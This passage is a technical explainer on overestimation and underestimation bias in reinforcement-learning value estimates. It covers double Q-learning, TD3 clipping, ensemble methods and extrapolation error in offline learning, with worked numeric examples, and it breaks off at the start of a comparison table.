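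Bootstrapping makes correction less reliable, because the evidence that would correct one state's value may come from a different state. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of seven states. The agent starts at the top, goes left or right at each level, and receives a reward only at the bottom. It visits the top state in every episode but each of the four bottom states much less often. If the values at the bottom are wrong, the targets further up are wrong too, and more visits to the top state only train the network on those targets. The network also represents some states similarly, so a wrong update to one state's value can spoil a correct value in another.

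An agent that stores its values in a table would eventually correct such errors if it kept visiting every state. With function approximation, correction can be extremely slow. Kumar and colleagues prove that in a family of tasks with 2^H states, the number of updates needed grows exponentially with H, even when the approximator can represent the correct values almost perfectly.

They also trained a network on small tasks whose correct values they could compute. They gave it every possible transition, so a lack of exploration couldn't explain any failure. The error still tended to grow for long periods in the states that the policy visited most, whereas in a bandit it shrank there until learning had converged. These experiments counted overestimates and underestimates alike, so they show that online experience can fail to correct errors in value, but not that overestimates in particular persist.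 An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't collect new experience, so it doesn't get even this unreliable correction.

### Rewards that favour repeating an action

A reward can also start a cycle of overestimation without unlucky noise. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in networks with layers shared across all states and a separate output for each action.

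Suppose an agent in a maze moves left, collects a point and ends up in a position that looks almost the same. Training on this step raises the value of moving left in the old position. Because the two positions look alike, the value of moving left in the new position rises too. If it becomes the highest value there, the target will contain this higher value the next time the network trains on the same step, and the value of moving left will rise again.

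If the network trains repeatedly on this one step, and moving left keeps the highest value, the estimate grows toward a limit of r/(1−γ), the return the agent would get if it collected the point at every step forever.

Chen and colleagues looked for this pattern in the Atari game Alien, which has 18 possible actions. In each training batch of 32 stored steps, they counted how often the highest-valued action in the next state matched the action just taken. If the two were unrelated, we would expect about two matches per batch. They found a pronounced bias towards repeating the action. But repetition is often correct in such games, since walking down a corridor takes many steps in the same direction. The count alone therefore doesn't show that the values are wrong.

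A second experiment tested whether breaking the cycle helps. After any step with a positive reward, the learning target could no longer use the value of repeating the same action. This clearly improved scores in Alien. It made less difference in Amidar, Bank Heist and Breakout, where in some cases the agent did as well or slightly better without the restriction. The cycle is a plausible source of harm in some games, but the evidence that removing it helps comes mainly from Alien. Chen and colleagues suggest that Alien benefits because its rewards are frequent. Where rewards are rarer, they think some self-reinforcement may help by strengthening a weak learning signal.

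## How do double and clipped estimators reduce the bias, and what do they leave?

A double estimator reduces the maximization bias by using one set of estimates to select the best action and a separate set to estimate its value. Suppose again that both doors are worth 6 and that each estimate is equally likely to be 4 too high or 4 too low. If the agent picks a door using one set and takes its value from a second, independent set, it expects the correct value of 6 on average. An overestimate in the first set can get a door picked, but it does not make the second set's estimate of that door any more likely to be too high.

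### Double Q-learning

In 2010, van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, applied this idea to Q-learning. The agent keeps two tables, Q_A and Q_B, and repeats these steps:

1. It uses both tables to choose an action a in state s, then observes the reward r and the next state s′.
2. It picks one of the two tables at random to update.
3. If it picks Q_A, it finds the action a* that has the highest value in s′ according to Q_A.
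4. It looks up the value of a* in Q_B and makes the update

Q_A(s,a) ← Q_A(s,a) + η [ r + γ Q_B(s′,a*) − Q_A(s,a) ]

If the agent picks Q_B in step 2, the tables swap roles.

Suppose that, in the corridor leading to the two doors, Q_A holds 10 for the right door and 5 for the left, while Q_B, which was updated on different walks, holds 6 and 5. The reward for the walk is 1, the corridor's entry in Q_A is 4, γ is 0.9 and η is 0.5. The right door has the higher value in Q_A, so the target uses that door's value in Q_B. The target is therefore 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and the new entry in Q_A is 5.2. Q-learning with Q_A alone would have raised the entry to 7.

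Van Hasselt proved that both tables converge to the optimal values with probability one. He assumed that the task has finitely many states and actions, γ is below 1, rewards have finite variance, the agent updates every entry infinitely often, and the learning rates shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. The proof splits the target into Q-learning's own target, which pulls the entries towards the optimal values, and γ times the difference between the tables' values for a*. This difference shrinks to zero because the agent picks the table to update at random.

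Q-learning also converges under similar conditions, so convergence is no reason to prefer either algorithm. They differ in how wrong their values are before they converge, which van Hasselt tested on roulette. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away for a reward of zero. After a bet it faced the same choice again, with γ at 0.95. Walking away is therefore the best action, and no bet is worth more than −5.3 cents.

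After 100,000 trials, each of which updated every action once, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. The values were so close because every bet leads back to the same state, so every target contained the same inflated maximum. The learning rate in that run was 1/n, where n is the number of updates to an entry, so each entry was the average of all its past targets. A rate of 1/n^0.8 gives older targets less weight, and it lowered the values to about $9.60. Double Q-learning came close to the correct values much sooner and did not noticeably underestimate them.

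The second test was the small grid with random rewards of 10 and −12 that Wagenbach and Sabatelli also used. Double Q-learning collected much more reward per step than Q-learning. Yet after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting square was hardly any closer to the correct value of 0.36, so the better behaviour can't have come from a more accurate value there. Behaviour depends on the order of the action values in each square, which can be right even when the values themselves are far off.

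### Two actions, four estimators

A smaller example shows where the remaining error comes from. One action is worth 1 and another is worth 0, and every estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that picks the higher of two such estimates picks the better action 76 percent of the time. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution and φ for its density, the average of the higher estimate is

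Φ(1/√2) + √2 φ(1/√2) = 0.76 + 0.44 = 1.20

The action that the agent picks has an average true value of 0.76, and the average error in its estimate is 0.44.

A double estimator takes the value of the picked action from a second set of estimates. The error there averages zero, so the 0.44 disappears and 0.76 remains. This underestimates the value of the best action by 0.24, because the agent picks the worse action 24 percent of the time and positive errors no longer offset these mistakes.

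Van Hasselt proves in general that if the second set of estimates is unbiased and independent of the first, the expected value of the double estimate is a weighted average of the actions' true values, where each weight is the chance that the first set picks that action. This average can't exceed the highest true value, and it is lower whenever the first set sometimes picks a worse action. If all the actions are equally good, there is no shortfall. With two actions, the shortfall is largest when the gap between their true values is about as large as the errors in the estimates.

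The double estimate of 0.76 is too low as an estimate of the best action's value, which a Q-learning target is meant to contain. But an agent that chose its actions with the first set would earn exactly 0.76 on average, so the estimate has no error if overestimation is defined as predicted value minus the return of the agent's own policy.

A clipped estimator also picks the action with the first set, but then takes the lower of the two estimates for that action. The result cannot exceed the second estimate, so it averages at most 0.76, and with independent errors it averages 0.42. Maxmin Q-learning first takes the lower of the two estimates for every action, then picks the highest of those.

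| Estimator | Average estimate | Compared with the best action | Compared with the picked action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single maximum | 1.20 | +0.20 | +0.44 |
| Double | 0.76 | −0.24 | 0 |
| Maxmin with two estimates | 0.56 | −0.44 | −0.24 |
| Clipped | 0.42 | −0.58 | −0.34 |

The table gives every estimate the same error, which makes methods that need two sets of estimates look better than they are. If the two sets come from splitting one dataset, a single set made from all the data would have errors 0.71 times as large, and its maximum would average 1.08. For one choice between these two actions, splitting the data makes the estimate less accurate. Splitting helps when many actions are about equally good and bootstrapping compounds the bias, as in roulette.

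### Why Double DQN still overestimates

Double DQN gets its second set of estimates almost for free, because van Hasselt and colleagues reuse DQN's frozen target network to evaluate the action that the current network selects. With θ for the current weights, θ⁻ for the frozen ones, and argmax for the action with the highest value, the target is

r + γ Q(s′, argmax Q(s′,a; θ); θ⁻)

Immediately after a refresh, the two networks are identical, so the target is the same as DQN's. Training then makes them differ until the next refresh, which comes after 7,500 updates in the tuned version. Both networks still contain any error that was present at the last refresh and that training has not yet removed.

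In the two-action example, the double estimate averages 0.76 + 0.44ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the errors in the two sets. It rises from 0.76 with no correlation to 1.20 with perfect correlation, which is the same as the single maximum. At a correlation of 0.9 it is 1.16, so almost all the overestimation has returned. At about 0.55 it happens to equal 1, because the remaining overestimation cancels the loss from picking the wrong action.

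We therefore expect Double DQN to overestimate less than DQN, but still to overestimate. This is consistent with Nagarajan and colleagues' results, which showed overestimation in all but one of 57 Atari games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where their agents earned no reward. Their own algorithm, Deep Double Q-learning, trains two value functions, as the original tabular Double Q-learning did. Each function selects the actions for its own targets and uses the other function's frozen copy to evaluate them. The two functions train on different random samples from one replay buffer, and the agent acts on the average of their values.

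In the main version, the functions share every layer of the network except the last. Averaged over five training runs per game, this version overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games and scored higher in 47. The new algorithm also makes half as many updates as Double DQN, which alone could slow the growth of errors. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore doubled its updates on 11 games, and it still overestimated less than Double DQN, though its scores fell. Halving Double DQN's updates didn't improve its scores. The improvement therefore seems to come from the second value function.

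A third version, between this one and the one with two entirely separate networks, shares only the early layers that process the image. Its estimates also fell between those of the other two and were often too low, but it scored 32 percent above Double DQN, about as well as the main version. The entirely separate networks gained less. They come closest to van Hasselt's independent tables, but each has to learn to interpret the screen on its own.

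### Clipping in TD3

The correlation problem is worse in actor-critic methods. Fujimoto and colleagues tried an actor-critic version of Double DQN, in which the current actor chooses the next action and the frozen critic evaluates it. This version overestimated about as much as DDPG because the actor changed so slowly that the current and frozen networks stayed too similar.

They then tried full double Q-learning, with two actors and two critics. Each actor learned from its own critic, and each critic took its targets from the other. This reduced the overestimation but didn't eliminate it, because the critics still learned from the same replay buffer and from each other's estimates. In some states, the second critic's estimate for the first actor's action was even higher than the first critic's, so using it to correct the first critic made the target more optimistic.

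Clipped double Q-learning avoids this by always using the lower of the two values. Fujimoto and colleagues built it into an algorithm called TD3, whose target is

r + γ min( Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′) )

Here Q₁ and Q₂ are the frozen copies of the two critics, and a′ is the action chosen by a frozen copy of the actor, with a little random noise added. Both critics train towards this target on the same data, and the actor learns only from the first critic. TD3 also updates the actor once for every two critic updates, so that the critics' errors can shrink before the actor responds to them.

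The minimum of the critics' estimates can be too low, and Fujimoto and colleagues accept this deliberately. The actor moves towards overrated actions, which spreads overestimates into later targets. It avoids underrated actions, so their values mostly stay out of those targets. The minimum also tends to be lower where the critics' errors are larger, which steers the actor towards states whose values are better known. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that underestimation may slow improvement, whereas overestimation can drive the actor towards high values that don't exist.

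This argument covers the actions the actor avoids, but clipping also lowers the value of the action the actor takes, and bootstrapping passes that shortfall back to earlier states. If the critics had fresh, independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 at every step, the minimum would be 0.56 too low on average for a fixed action. With γ at 0.99 in a task that never ends, the estimate would settle 56 too low, by the same recursion that compounds overestimates. Real critics share many of their errors, which makes the effect much smaller. Underestimates are also harder for experience to correct, as in the example of the uncertain door.

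Clipping greatly reduced the critic's overestimation on the simulated hopper and walker. To see how much it contributed to performance, Fujimoto and colleagues tested TD3 without it, and then with each of the two alternatives they had tried first in its place. The table gives average returns at the end of training, over ten runs of a million steps each.

| Version of TD3 | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
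|---|---|---|---|---|
| With clipping | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without clipping | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Double Q-learning with two actors | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Double DQN style | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

Clipping helped a lot on three of the four robots but brought no benefit on HalfCheetah. Adding clipping alone to a tuned version of DDPG lowered the return on HalfCheetah from 8,401 to 6,470 but raised it on Ant from 564 to 3,819. *ADDQ* confirms the general pattern for continuous control. Its double estimator, which adapts to local uncertainty, outperforms the plain single and double estimators but performs far worse than clipping.

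### How underestimation can sustain itself

An underestimate can also keep an agent from finding the best policy. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two states and γ = 0.99. In the second state, every action gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same state, so the state's value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 1.1 or move to the second state for a reward of 1. Staying forever is worth 110, while leaving is worth 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.

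At each update, every estimate gets a new independent error spread evenly between −1 and 1. Ren and colleagues look for fixed points, which are values that an average update leaves unchanged. For double Q-learning, the first state has three fixed points: the correct value, 110, and two that are too low, 101.159 and 100.162.

At 100.162, staying one more step looks worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.162 = 100.26, only 0.26 more than leaving. Errors of up to 1 often reverse a difference that small, so staying has the higher selecting estimate only 62 percent of the time. The other 38 percent of the time, the evaluating estimate gives the lower value of leaving, and the average is again 100.162. The value stays low because it keeps the difference small enough for errors to reverse. At 110 the difference is 10, which errors of this size can't reverse.

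If every update had exactly its average effect, a starting value below 101.159 would fall to 100.162 and a higher one would rise to 110. Updates are noisy, so an agent may eventually escape the lower point. Ren and colleagues compare such points to saddle points in optimization, which can delay learning for a long time without stopping it permanently. They also prove that every fixed point of double Q-learning is the true value of some policy. The lower point here is the value of a policy that stays 62 percent of the time. As in the two-action example, this estimate is accurate if the learner keeps making mistakes but too low if it could stop making them.

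Plain Q-learning does no better here. It takes the higher of two such errors, which adds 1/3 on average, so it would value the second state at (1 + 1/3)/0.01 = 133. Leaving then looks almost as good as staying. A similar calculation for the first state gives a single fixed point, at which the agent chooses to stay about 60 percent of the time, whereas double Q-learning can at least settle on the correct value.

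In a slightly modified version of the task, clipped double Q-learning also has several fixed points. Ren and colleagues address this by calculating a second value for each state from a simplified model of the recorded experience and using it as a lower bound on the target. On Atari games, this improved both scores and learning speed.

### Methods with an adjustable bias

The single maximum is too high, and the double and clipped estimators can be too low. Van Hasselt considered estimating the bias and subtracting it, but its size depends on the number of actions and on the unknown distributions of rewards and transitions. Later methods instead have a setting that raises or lowers the estimate, and the programmer has to find a good value by experiment.

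In Maxmin Q-learning the setting is the number of estimates, N. Lan and colleagues derive the bias for M equally good actions whose errors are independent and spread evenly between −τ and τ. It is

γτ(1 − 2t), where t = M! / [(M + 1/N)(M − 1 + 1/N) … (1 + 1/N)]

With N = 1, this is Thrun and Schwartz's formula for Q-learning. As N grows, the bias falls towards −γτ. For four actions, the bias is 0.60γτ with one estimate, 0.19γτ with two and −0.07γτ with three. No whole number of estimates makes the bias exactly zero, and the number that brings it closest to zero rises with the number of actions.

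Taking the minimum of several estimates can also make targets less noisy, even when the estimates have to share the data. Under the same assumptions, Lan and colleagues show that this happens with eight or more estimates. They also tested Maxmin Q-learning on Mountain Car, in which a car must reach a goal in as few steps as possible, and added random noise to the reward of −1 per step. With little noise, it performed about as well as Q-learning and Double Q-learning. As the noise grew, it stayed much more stable than either. When the noise had a standard deviation of 50, Q-learning couldn't reach the goal within 5,000 steps.

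Randomized Ensembled Double Q-learning, an actor-critic method, also trains a set of critics, but takes the minimum over only a few, drawn at random for each target. The number drawn controls how pessimistic the target is. If the critics' errors are independent and standard normal, the minimum for a fixed action is on average 0.56 too low with two critics and 0.85 too low with three. As long as the number drawn stays the same, the programmer can add critics to the set without making the target more pessimistic.

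*Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* describes a target equal to the critics' average minus β times their standard deviation, so β continuously adjusts how far the target falls below the average. If two critics give 10 and 6, their average is 8 and their standard deviation is 2. Setting β = 1 then gives a target of 6, the same as clipping, while β = 0.5 gives 7. Some methods adjust β during training, for example by estimating the critics' current error.

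One value of β rarely suits every action. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* proves that a related penalty prevents overestimation if it is large enough for the most uncertain action in any state. A penalty of that size is usually larger than necessary for the other actions.

In truncated quantile critics, each critic outputs a list of possible returns that together represent a probability distribution. The algorithm pools the lists from all the critics, drops the highest numbers and builds its target from the rest. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) introduced the method to allow finer control over the bias than adding or removing a whole critic. But the highest numbers may be returns that actually occur. Suppose a critic correctly represents the right door as 0, 0, 12 and 12, which averages 6. Dropping the highest number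 lowers the average to 4, so an accurate estimate becomes too low. According to *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), performance is sensitive to how many numbers the algorithm drops, and the best choice differs between environments.

Another approach is to reduce the errors themselves, so there is less bias to offset. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024) cites evidence that layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, can improve performance without overestimation and make the pessimistic minimum unnecessary. *A Tutorial* (2025) also lists normalization and periodically resetting parts of the network as possible replacements for pessimism in online learning.

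### What recent methods still have to tune

Several methods from 2026 try to apply pessimism only where an agent needs it. Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, lower each value by a random amount that tends to be larger where the critic is less certain. They warn that too large a penalty can make a better but less familiar action look worse. In their example, a familiar action worth 1 is overestimated by 0.01 and penalized by 0.01, while an unfamiliar action worth 2 is overestimated by 0.1 and penalized by 0.5. They conclude that the penalties reverse the agent's preference, but the adjusted values are 1 and 1.6, so the better action still ranks higher. Their warning is sound, though, because a penalty above 1.1 on the unfamiliar action would reverse the order.

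*CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) returns to separating selection from evaluation. To build a target, the method ranks several possible next actions by the average of two selecting critics, minus a penalty for their disagreement. It narrows the list only if the gap between the leading action and the rest is large compared with the uncertainty. A third critic then helps to choose from the list and evaluates the chosen action, but its estimate is capped at the selecting critics' average. The method moves the ordinary target part of the way towards this capped value, and by less when the evidence is weak.

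Zou and colleagues added this procedure to three existing algorithms, including TD3, and tested each on four simulated robots. It achieved the highest average return in all twelve combinations. But someone still has to choose how many actions to consider, how far the list may shrink, how heavily to penalise disagreement and how long the correction should last. Disagreement also can't reveal an error that both selecting critics share, so Zou and colleagues add a minimum level of uncertainty, which they have to set in advance.

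The choice of settings matters more in tasks with many actions. In *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) simulated 40 slot machines whose payouts had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, so the true value of every machine was 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the highest estimated value at the end of training was 32.8 for Q-learning and −40.2 for Double Q-learning.

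Van Hasselt's proof implies no bias when all the actions are equally good, as long as the evaluating estimates are unbiased and independent of the selecting ones. Those conditions must have failed in this simulation, probably because the agent used both tables to decide which machine to play. If a machine's value in one table is too low, the agent plays it less and is slow to correct the error, even if that machine has the highest value in the other table.

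Li and colleagues' method lets one table select its K highest-valued actions. The other table then picks the action it values most among these K and supplies the value. With K = 1, this is Double Q-learning. When K includes every action, each table learns from the other's maximum, which brings the overestimation back. With 40 machines, the highest value was −2.4 at K = 4 and 3.9 at K = 5, so the bias nearly disappears between the two. The best K was 3 for 20 machines and 6 for 80.

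They also tested the method with neural networks on six simple video games, after multiplying the number of available actions by 20 or 40. They tried every K from 2 to 8 and compared the best result with eight other algorithms at fixed settings. The new method scored highest in all six games, with 8.6 against 5.6 for the next-best algorithm in Asterix and 13.9 against 12.2 in Breakout. Picking the best of seven settings favours the new method, for the same reason that picking the highest estimate inflates a value. K = 8 alone would still have outscored the other eight algorithms in all six games, but K = 2 would have done so in only one.

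The best K was 2 in Space Invaders, 3 in Asterix, 4 in Seaquest, 7 in Breakout, and 8 in Pixelcopter and Pong. Li and colleagues found these values by training agents at every setting, and they leave to future work a method that adjusts K during learning.

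## Why do agents trained on fixed data overrate actions they never saw?

A dataset of past decisions shows what happened after the actions taken, but not what would have happened after the others. For example, an agent that learns from hospital records may have to estimate the value of a treatment that no doctor gave to patients in a particular condition. A double estimator doesn't solve this problem, because both of its estimates are guesses when neither is based on any data about the action.

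Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. They define it as error in learned values that comes from a mismatch between the states and actions in the dataset and those the agent's current policy would produce. The error enters through the learning target, r + γQ(s′,a′). The dataset supplies the reward r and the next state s′, but the agent's policy picks the next action a′. If the dataset doesn't record a′ in s′, the agent moves the value of a recorded action towards a guess about an unrecorded one. Recent work, such as *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) and *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026), still explains the problem this way.

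### Three sources of the error

The most obvious source of error is missing data. If the dataset has no record of an action in some state, the action's estimated value depends on similar records and on how the approximator generalizes from them. If there are no similar records, the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong.

Agents can also misjudge actions that the dataset does contain, because a few records may not reflect the true odds. An action that succeeds half the time may have succeeded in all three of its recorded attempts. Fujimoto and colleagues call this model bias.

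They call the remaining source training mismatch. A network fits the most common states in its data best. Suppose the agent's policy spends most of its time in states that make up 1 percent of the dataset. Those states get only 1 percent of the weight in training, so the network's value estimates for them may be inaccurate even if there are enough records. Giving these records more weight can help, but it can't supply records that don't exist, as *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) also points out.

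Maximization makes the errors in the agent's targets and choices mostly positive, even though none of these sources of error is biased toward high values. An offline agent never collects the data that would correct these errors.

### Two agents, one dataset

Fujimoto and colleagues measured the harm on the simulated hopper, a one-legged robot, using the actor-critic method DDPG. In each of three experiments, one agent produced a million steps of data, and a second agent learned from them without collecting any of its own. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

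In the "final buffer" experiment, the first agent trained for a million steps with a lot of noise added to its actions, so the data would cover many situations. The second agent started from a new random network and trained on the complete dataset. Its value estimates were highly unstable, and it performed much worse than the first agent.

In the "imitation" experiment, the data came from an agent that had already learned the task, so the second agent saw only expert behaviour. The second agent soon began to take actions the expert would not have taken, and the data contained little evidence that those actions were bad. Its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

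In the most revealing experiment, called "concurrent", two agents trained side by side with the same algorithm and replay buffer. Only the first agent acted, with a little noise, and it added each step to the buffer. Its value estimates stayed stable, while the second agent's diverged. The second agent also did far worse in every trial, although the same data had been good enough for the first.

The data probably corrected only the first agent's mistakes. Suppose the first agent overrates the right door and the second overrates the left door, because they started from different random networks. The first agent opens the right door, gets less than it expected and adds this result to the buffer. Both agents can now lower their estimates for the right door. But neither agent opens the left door, so the second agent keeps overrating it.

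In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari games with Double DQN. The passive agents, which collected no data, generally failed there too. After 100 million steps, the active and passive agents preferred different actions in more than 75 percent of states on average. But the passive agents strongly overestimated some values in only about 12 of the games.

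In four games, Ostrovski and colleagues then computed the passive agent's targets from the active agent's values. The passive agent no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but it still failed to learn properly in all but the easiest games. An agent can therefore fail without runaway values. A small error in the value of a rarely seen action is enough if it makes that action look best.

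### The world in which the values would be correct

With a table instead of a network, we can say exactly what an offline agent learns. Fujimoto and colleagues define a new decision process from the dataset, the batch MDP, with the same states and actions as the real task. If the dataset contains action a in state s, the probability of moving to s′ is the share of those records that ended in s′:

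p_B(s′|s,a) = N(s,a,s′) / N(s,a)

Here N is the number of records. If the dataset doesn't contain the action in that state, taking the action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to the value its table entry had before training.

They prove that Q-learning on randomly drawn records from the dataset converges to the optimal values of the batch MDP. This follows because Q-learning converges to the optimal values of any finite MDP if it keeps updating every entry and the learning rate shrinks suitably. Random draws from the dataset produce each recorded outcome with the same probability as the batch MDP. Entries for unrecorded actions never change, which is correct because those actions give a reward equal to their initial values in the batch MDP.

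Suppose a machine has a green and a red button, and pressing either ends the episode. The dataset contains a thousand presses of the green button, which always gave a reward of 1, and none of the red button, which gives no reward. If both buttons start at 5 in the agent's value table, training lowers green to 1 but leaves red at 5. The agent therefore prefers red, and adding more green presses to the data won't change that. The error also spreads to earlier states. With γ at 0.9, an unrewarded step that leads to the machine gets a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 instead of 0.9, even if that step appears often in the data.

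These values would be correct in a world where the red button pays 5. If the agent could press it once online, it would find that the button pays nothing. A single update with a learning rate of 0.5 would lower the entry only to 2.5. Repeated training on the new record would bring it to 0, and the agent would switch to green.

Starting the table at 0 would also have prevented this mistake, but 0 is not always a cautious choice. In Mountain Car, each step gives a reward of −1, so every action is worth less than 0, and a table of zeros would make all the untried actions look better than the recorded ones.

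Now suppose the red button gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, so its expected reward is 1, while the green button always gives 3. The dataset contains a single red press, which happened to give 10. In the batch MDP, the red button gives 10 every time, so its value is 10. The agent presses red, expecting 10 but getting 1 on average, when green would have given it 3.

One online press would help less in this case. It would lose nine times in ten, leaving one win in two presses and a value of 5, still higher than 3. The agent would choose green only after three losses in a row, when the value would fall to 2.5.

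In nine datasets out of ten, the single red press would have lost, and the agent would have valued the button at 0, which is 1 too low. Over all possible datasets, the estimate averages 1, which is correct. But if the machine had twenty such red buttons, each pressed once, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one had won. The agent would then choose a button that had won and expect it to win every time.

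Fujimoto and colleagues also derive the exact error for any policy. They define ε as the true value minus the value in the batch MDP, so an overestimate makes ε negative:

ε(s,a) = Σ [ (p − p_B)(r + γQ_B(s′)) + γ p ε(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and p is the real probability of reaching s′. Q_B(s′) and ε(s′) are the batch value and the error for the action the policy takes in s′. For the red button that won once, ε is (0.1 − 1) × 10 = −9, which equals the true value, 1, minus the estimate, 10. The last term carries errors back from later states.

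A policy's estimated values are therefore free of error for every possible reward only if the dataset reflects the true outcome probabilities for every action the policy takes in every state it reaches. If an action always has the same outcome in a given state, one record of each of those actions is enough. If outcomes are random, even a large dataset may leave some error.

### What a neural network puts in place of the initial value

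The theorem doesn't carry over directly to neural networks. Their weights are shared across actions, so training on recorded actions also moves the estimated values of unrecorded ones away from their initial values. The dataset still doesn't determine those estimates, which depend on how the network generalizes.

Fujimoto and colleagues show that generalization can make a learner fail even when its data comes from the best policy. Their example has two states, and the only reward is 1 for taking action A in the first state. The best policy takes A there and then B in the second state to return, and the dataset contains only these two steps. The learner estimates an action's value in one state from records of the same action in other states. With γ at 0.9, it correctly values A in the first state at 5.26 and B in the second at 4.74. But it also values A in the second state at 5.26, so it takes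 A there and gets no reward. A tabular learner with values initialized to zero would have learned the best policy from the same two records.

Neural networks also tend to continue trends in a straight line beyond their data. If a robot's recorded forces go up to half the maximum, and their values rise from 3 to 5 over that range, the network may predict about 7 at full force, even if full force would knock the robot over. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) tested for this by training critics on recorded actions only, with no maximum over actions in the targets, and then searching for the actions where the critics' estimates were highest. In a hopper dataset, the recorded actions had an average size of 0.62 out of a possible 1, while the actions with the highest estimates averaged 0.95.

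*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar problem when it used a critic's gradient to adjust an agent's actions. It tried several ways to compute the gradient, and the one that produced actions furthest from the dataset didn't perform well. The paper suggests that those actions exploited errors in the critic.

Generalization can also make values grow without limit. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, trace this to a feedback loop called self-excitation. In one small network, changing the value at one point changed the value at a distant point by about 4.5 times as much. Suppose the distant point is the unrecorded action that supplies the target, and γ is 0.99. If an update raises the recorded action's value by 0.1, the target rises by 0.99 × 0.45, or about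 0.45. The recorded action's value is now further below its target, so the next update raises both again.

Yue and colleagues can predict this growth. In one run, they fitted a curve to the values between steps 450 and 500 and predicted a collapse at step 605, which is when the network's values stopped being valid numbers. Their theory leaves out the slowly changing target network that most agents use to limit such feedback, so it describes an extreme case. A lookup table can't diverge this way because its values have an upper limit.

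Stopping the growth in value estimates doesn't necessarily rank the actions correctly. Yue and colleagues found that layer normalization prevented divergence, but in the 2025 hopper test it only reduced the average size of the highest-valued actions from 0.95 to 0.94.

Offline agents can fail even without bootstrapping. Ostrovski and colleagues trained an agent normally, froze it, and let a copy continue learning from the frozen agent's play. The copy played well at first, but its scores soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. The same thing happened when the copy learned the values of the frozen policy, with no maximum in its targets, and even when it learned directly from complete returns.

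In these last two tests, the estimated values were accurate for the frozen agent's usual actions but often wrong, and sometimes too high, for its rare ones. The copy still took the action with the highest estimated value when it played, and that single use of the maximum was enough for the errors to make it play badly.

### When the agent learns a model of the world

Some agents learn a model of their environment that predicts the next state and reward, then practise inside that model. One might expect this to avoid the problem, since the environment works the same way whoever collects the data. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared online and offline versions of one such agent, DreamerV3, on 31 robot and game tasks.

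The offline agents generally did worse, for much the same reason as in the concurrent experiment. A policy that practises in a learned model can exploit the model's errors, such as rewards that don't exist. An online agent goes to the places where the model predicts a high reward, and the data it collects there correct the model. An offline agent can't correct the model this way, so it keeps practising on the errors. In a simple maze, only the online agent reached the goal. The places along its path had a median of 650 visits in the data, compared with 54.5 and 37 for the two offline agents.

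A better model didn't fully solve the problem. Chen and colleagues gave an offline agent an exact copy of the online agent's model at each training step, but the offline agent still did worse, by a lot in some tasks and very little in others. The online agent's data had made the model accurate in the states that agent visited, but the offline agent's policy led to different states.

### How much the data matter

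Agents can sometimes learn well from fixed data. Fujimoto and colleagues also trained DDPG on 5,000 steps of random actions in two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm. DDPG learned both tasks because the random actions covered most of what could happen.

Larger tasks need much more varied data. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) trained DQN and two related algorithms on 10 million steps from a single, partly trained agent in each of nine Atari games, and all three performed poorly. In an earlier study by Agarwal and colleagues, similar algorithms did about as well as an online agent when they learned from the 50 million steps of another agent's entire training history. That dataset was larger and more varied, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more.

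Expert data can be worse than mixed data. When Chen and colleagues kept only the second half of the online agent's data, collected when that agent was more skilled, the offline agents did worse than with the full dataset. Data collected partly for exploration helped because it covered more of the situations a different policy might reach.

A small amount of the agent's own experience helps a lot. In the Atari experiments, replacing 10 to 20 percent of the passive agent's training data with its own play greatly reduced the gap to the active agent, and replacing half removed it. Chen and colleagues let their offline agents act only when the model's predictions became much less accurate on the agent's own path than on the stored data. Across the 31 tasks, the agents' own experience averaged 5.67 percent of the original dataset, and they performed similarly to agents that regularly added 10 percent.

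## How can an agent trained on fixed data be kept from trusting untested actions?

Designers can intervene in three places when an agent can't test its estimates. They can limit which actions it may choose, lower the values it assigns to poorly recorded actions, or keep unrecorded actions out of the learning target. To compare these approaches, suppose a machine has four buttons, and pressing any of them ends the episode. The dataset contains 100 presses, and a network has learned these estimates:

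| Button | Recorded presses | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
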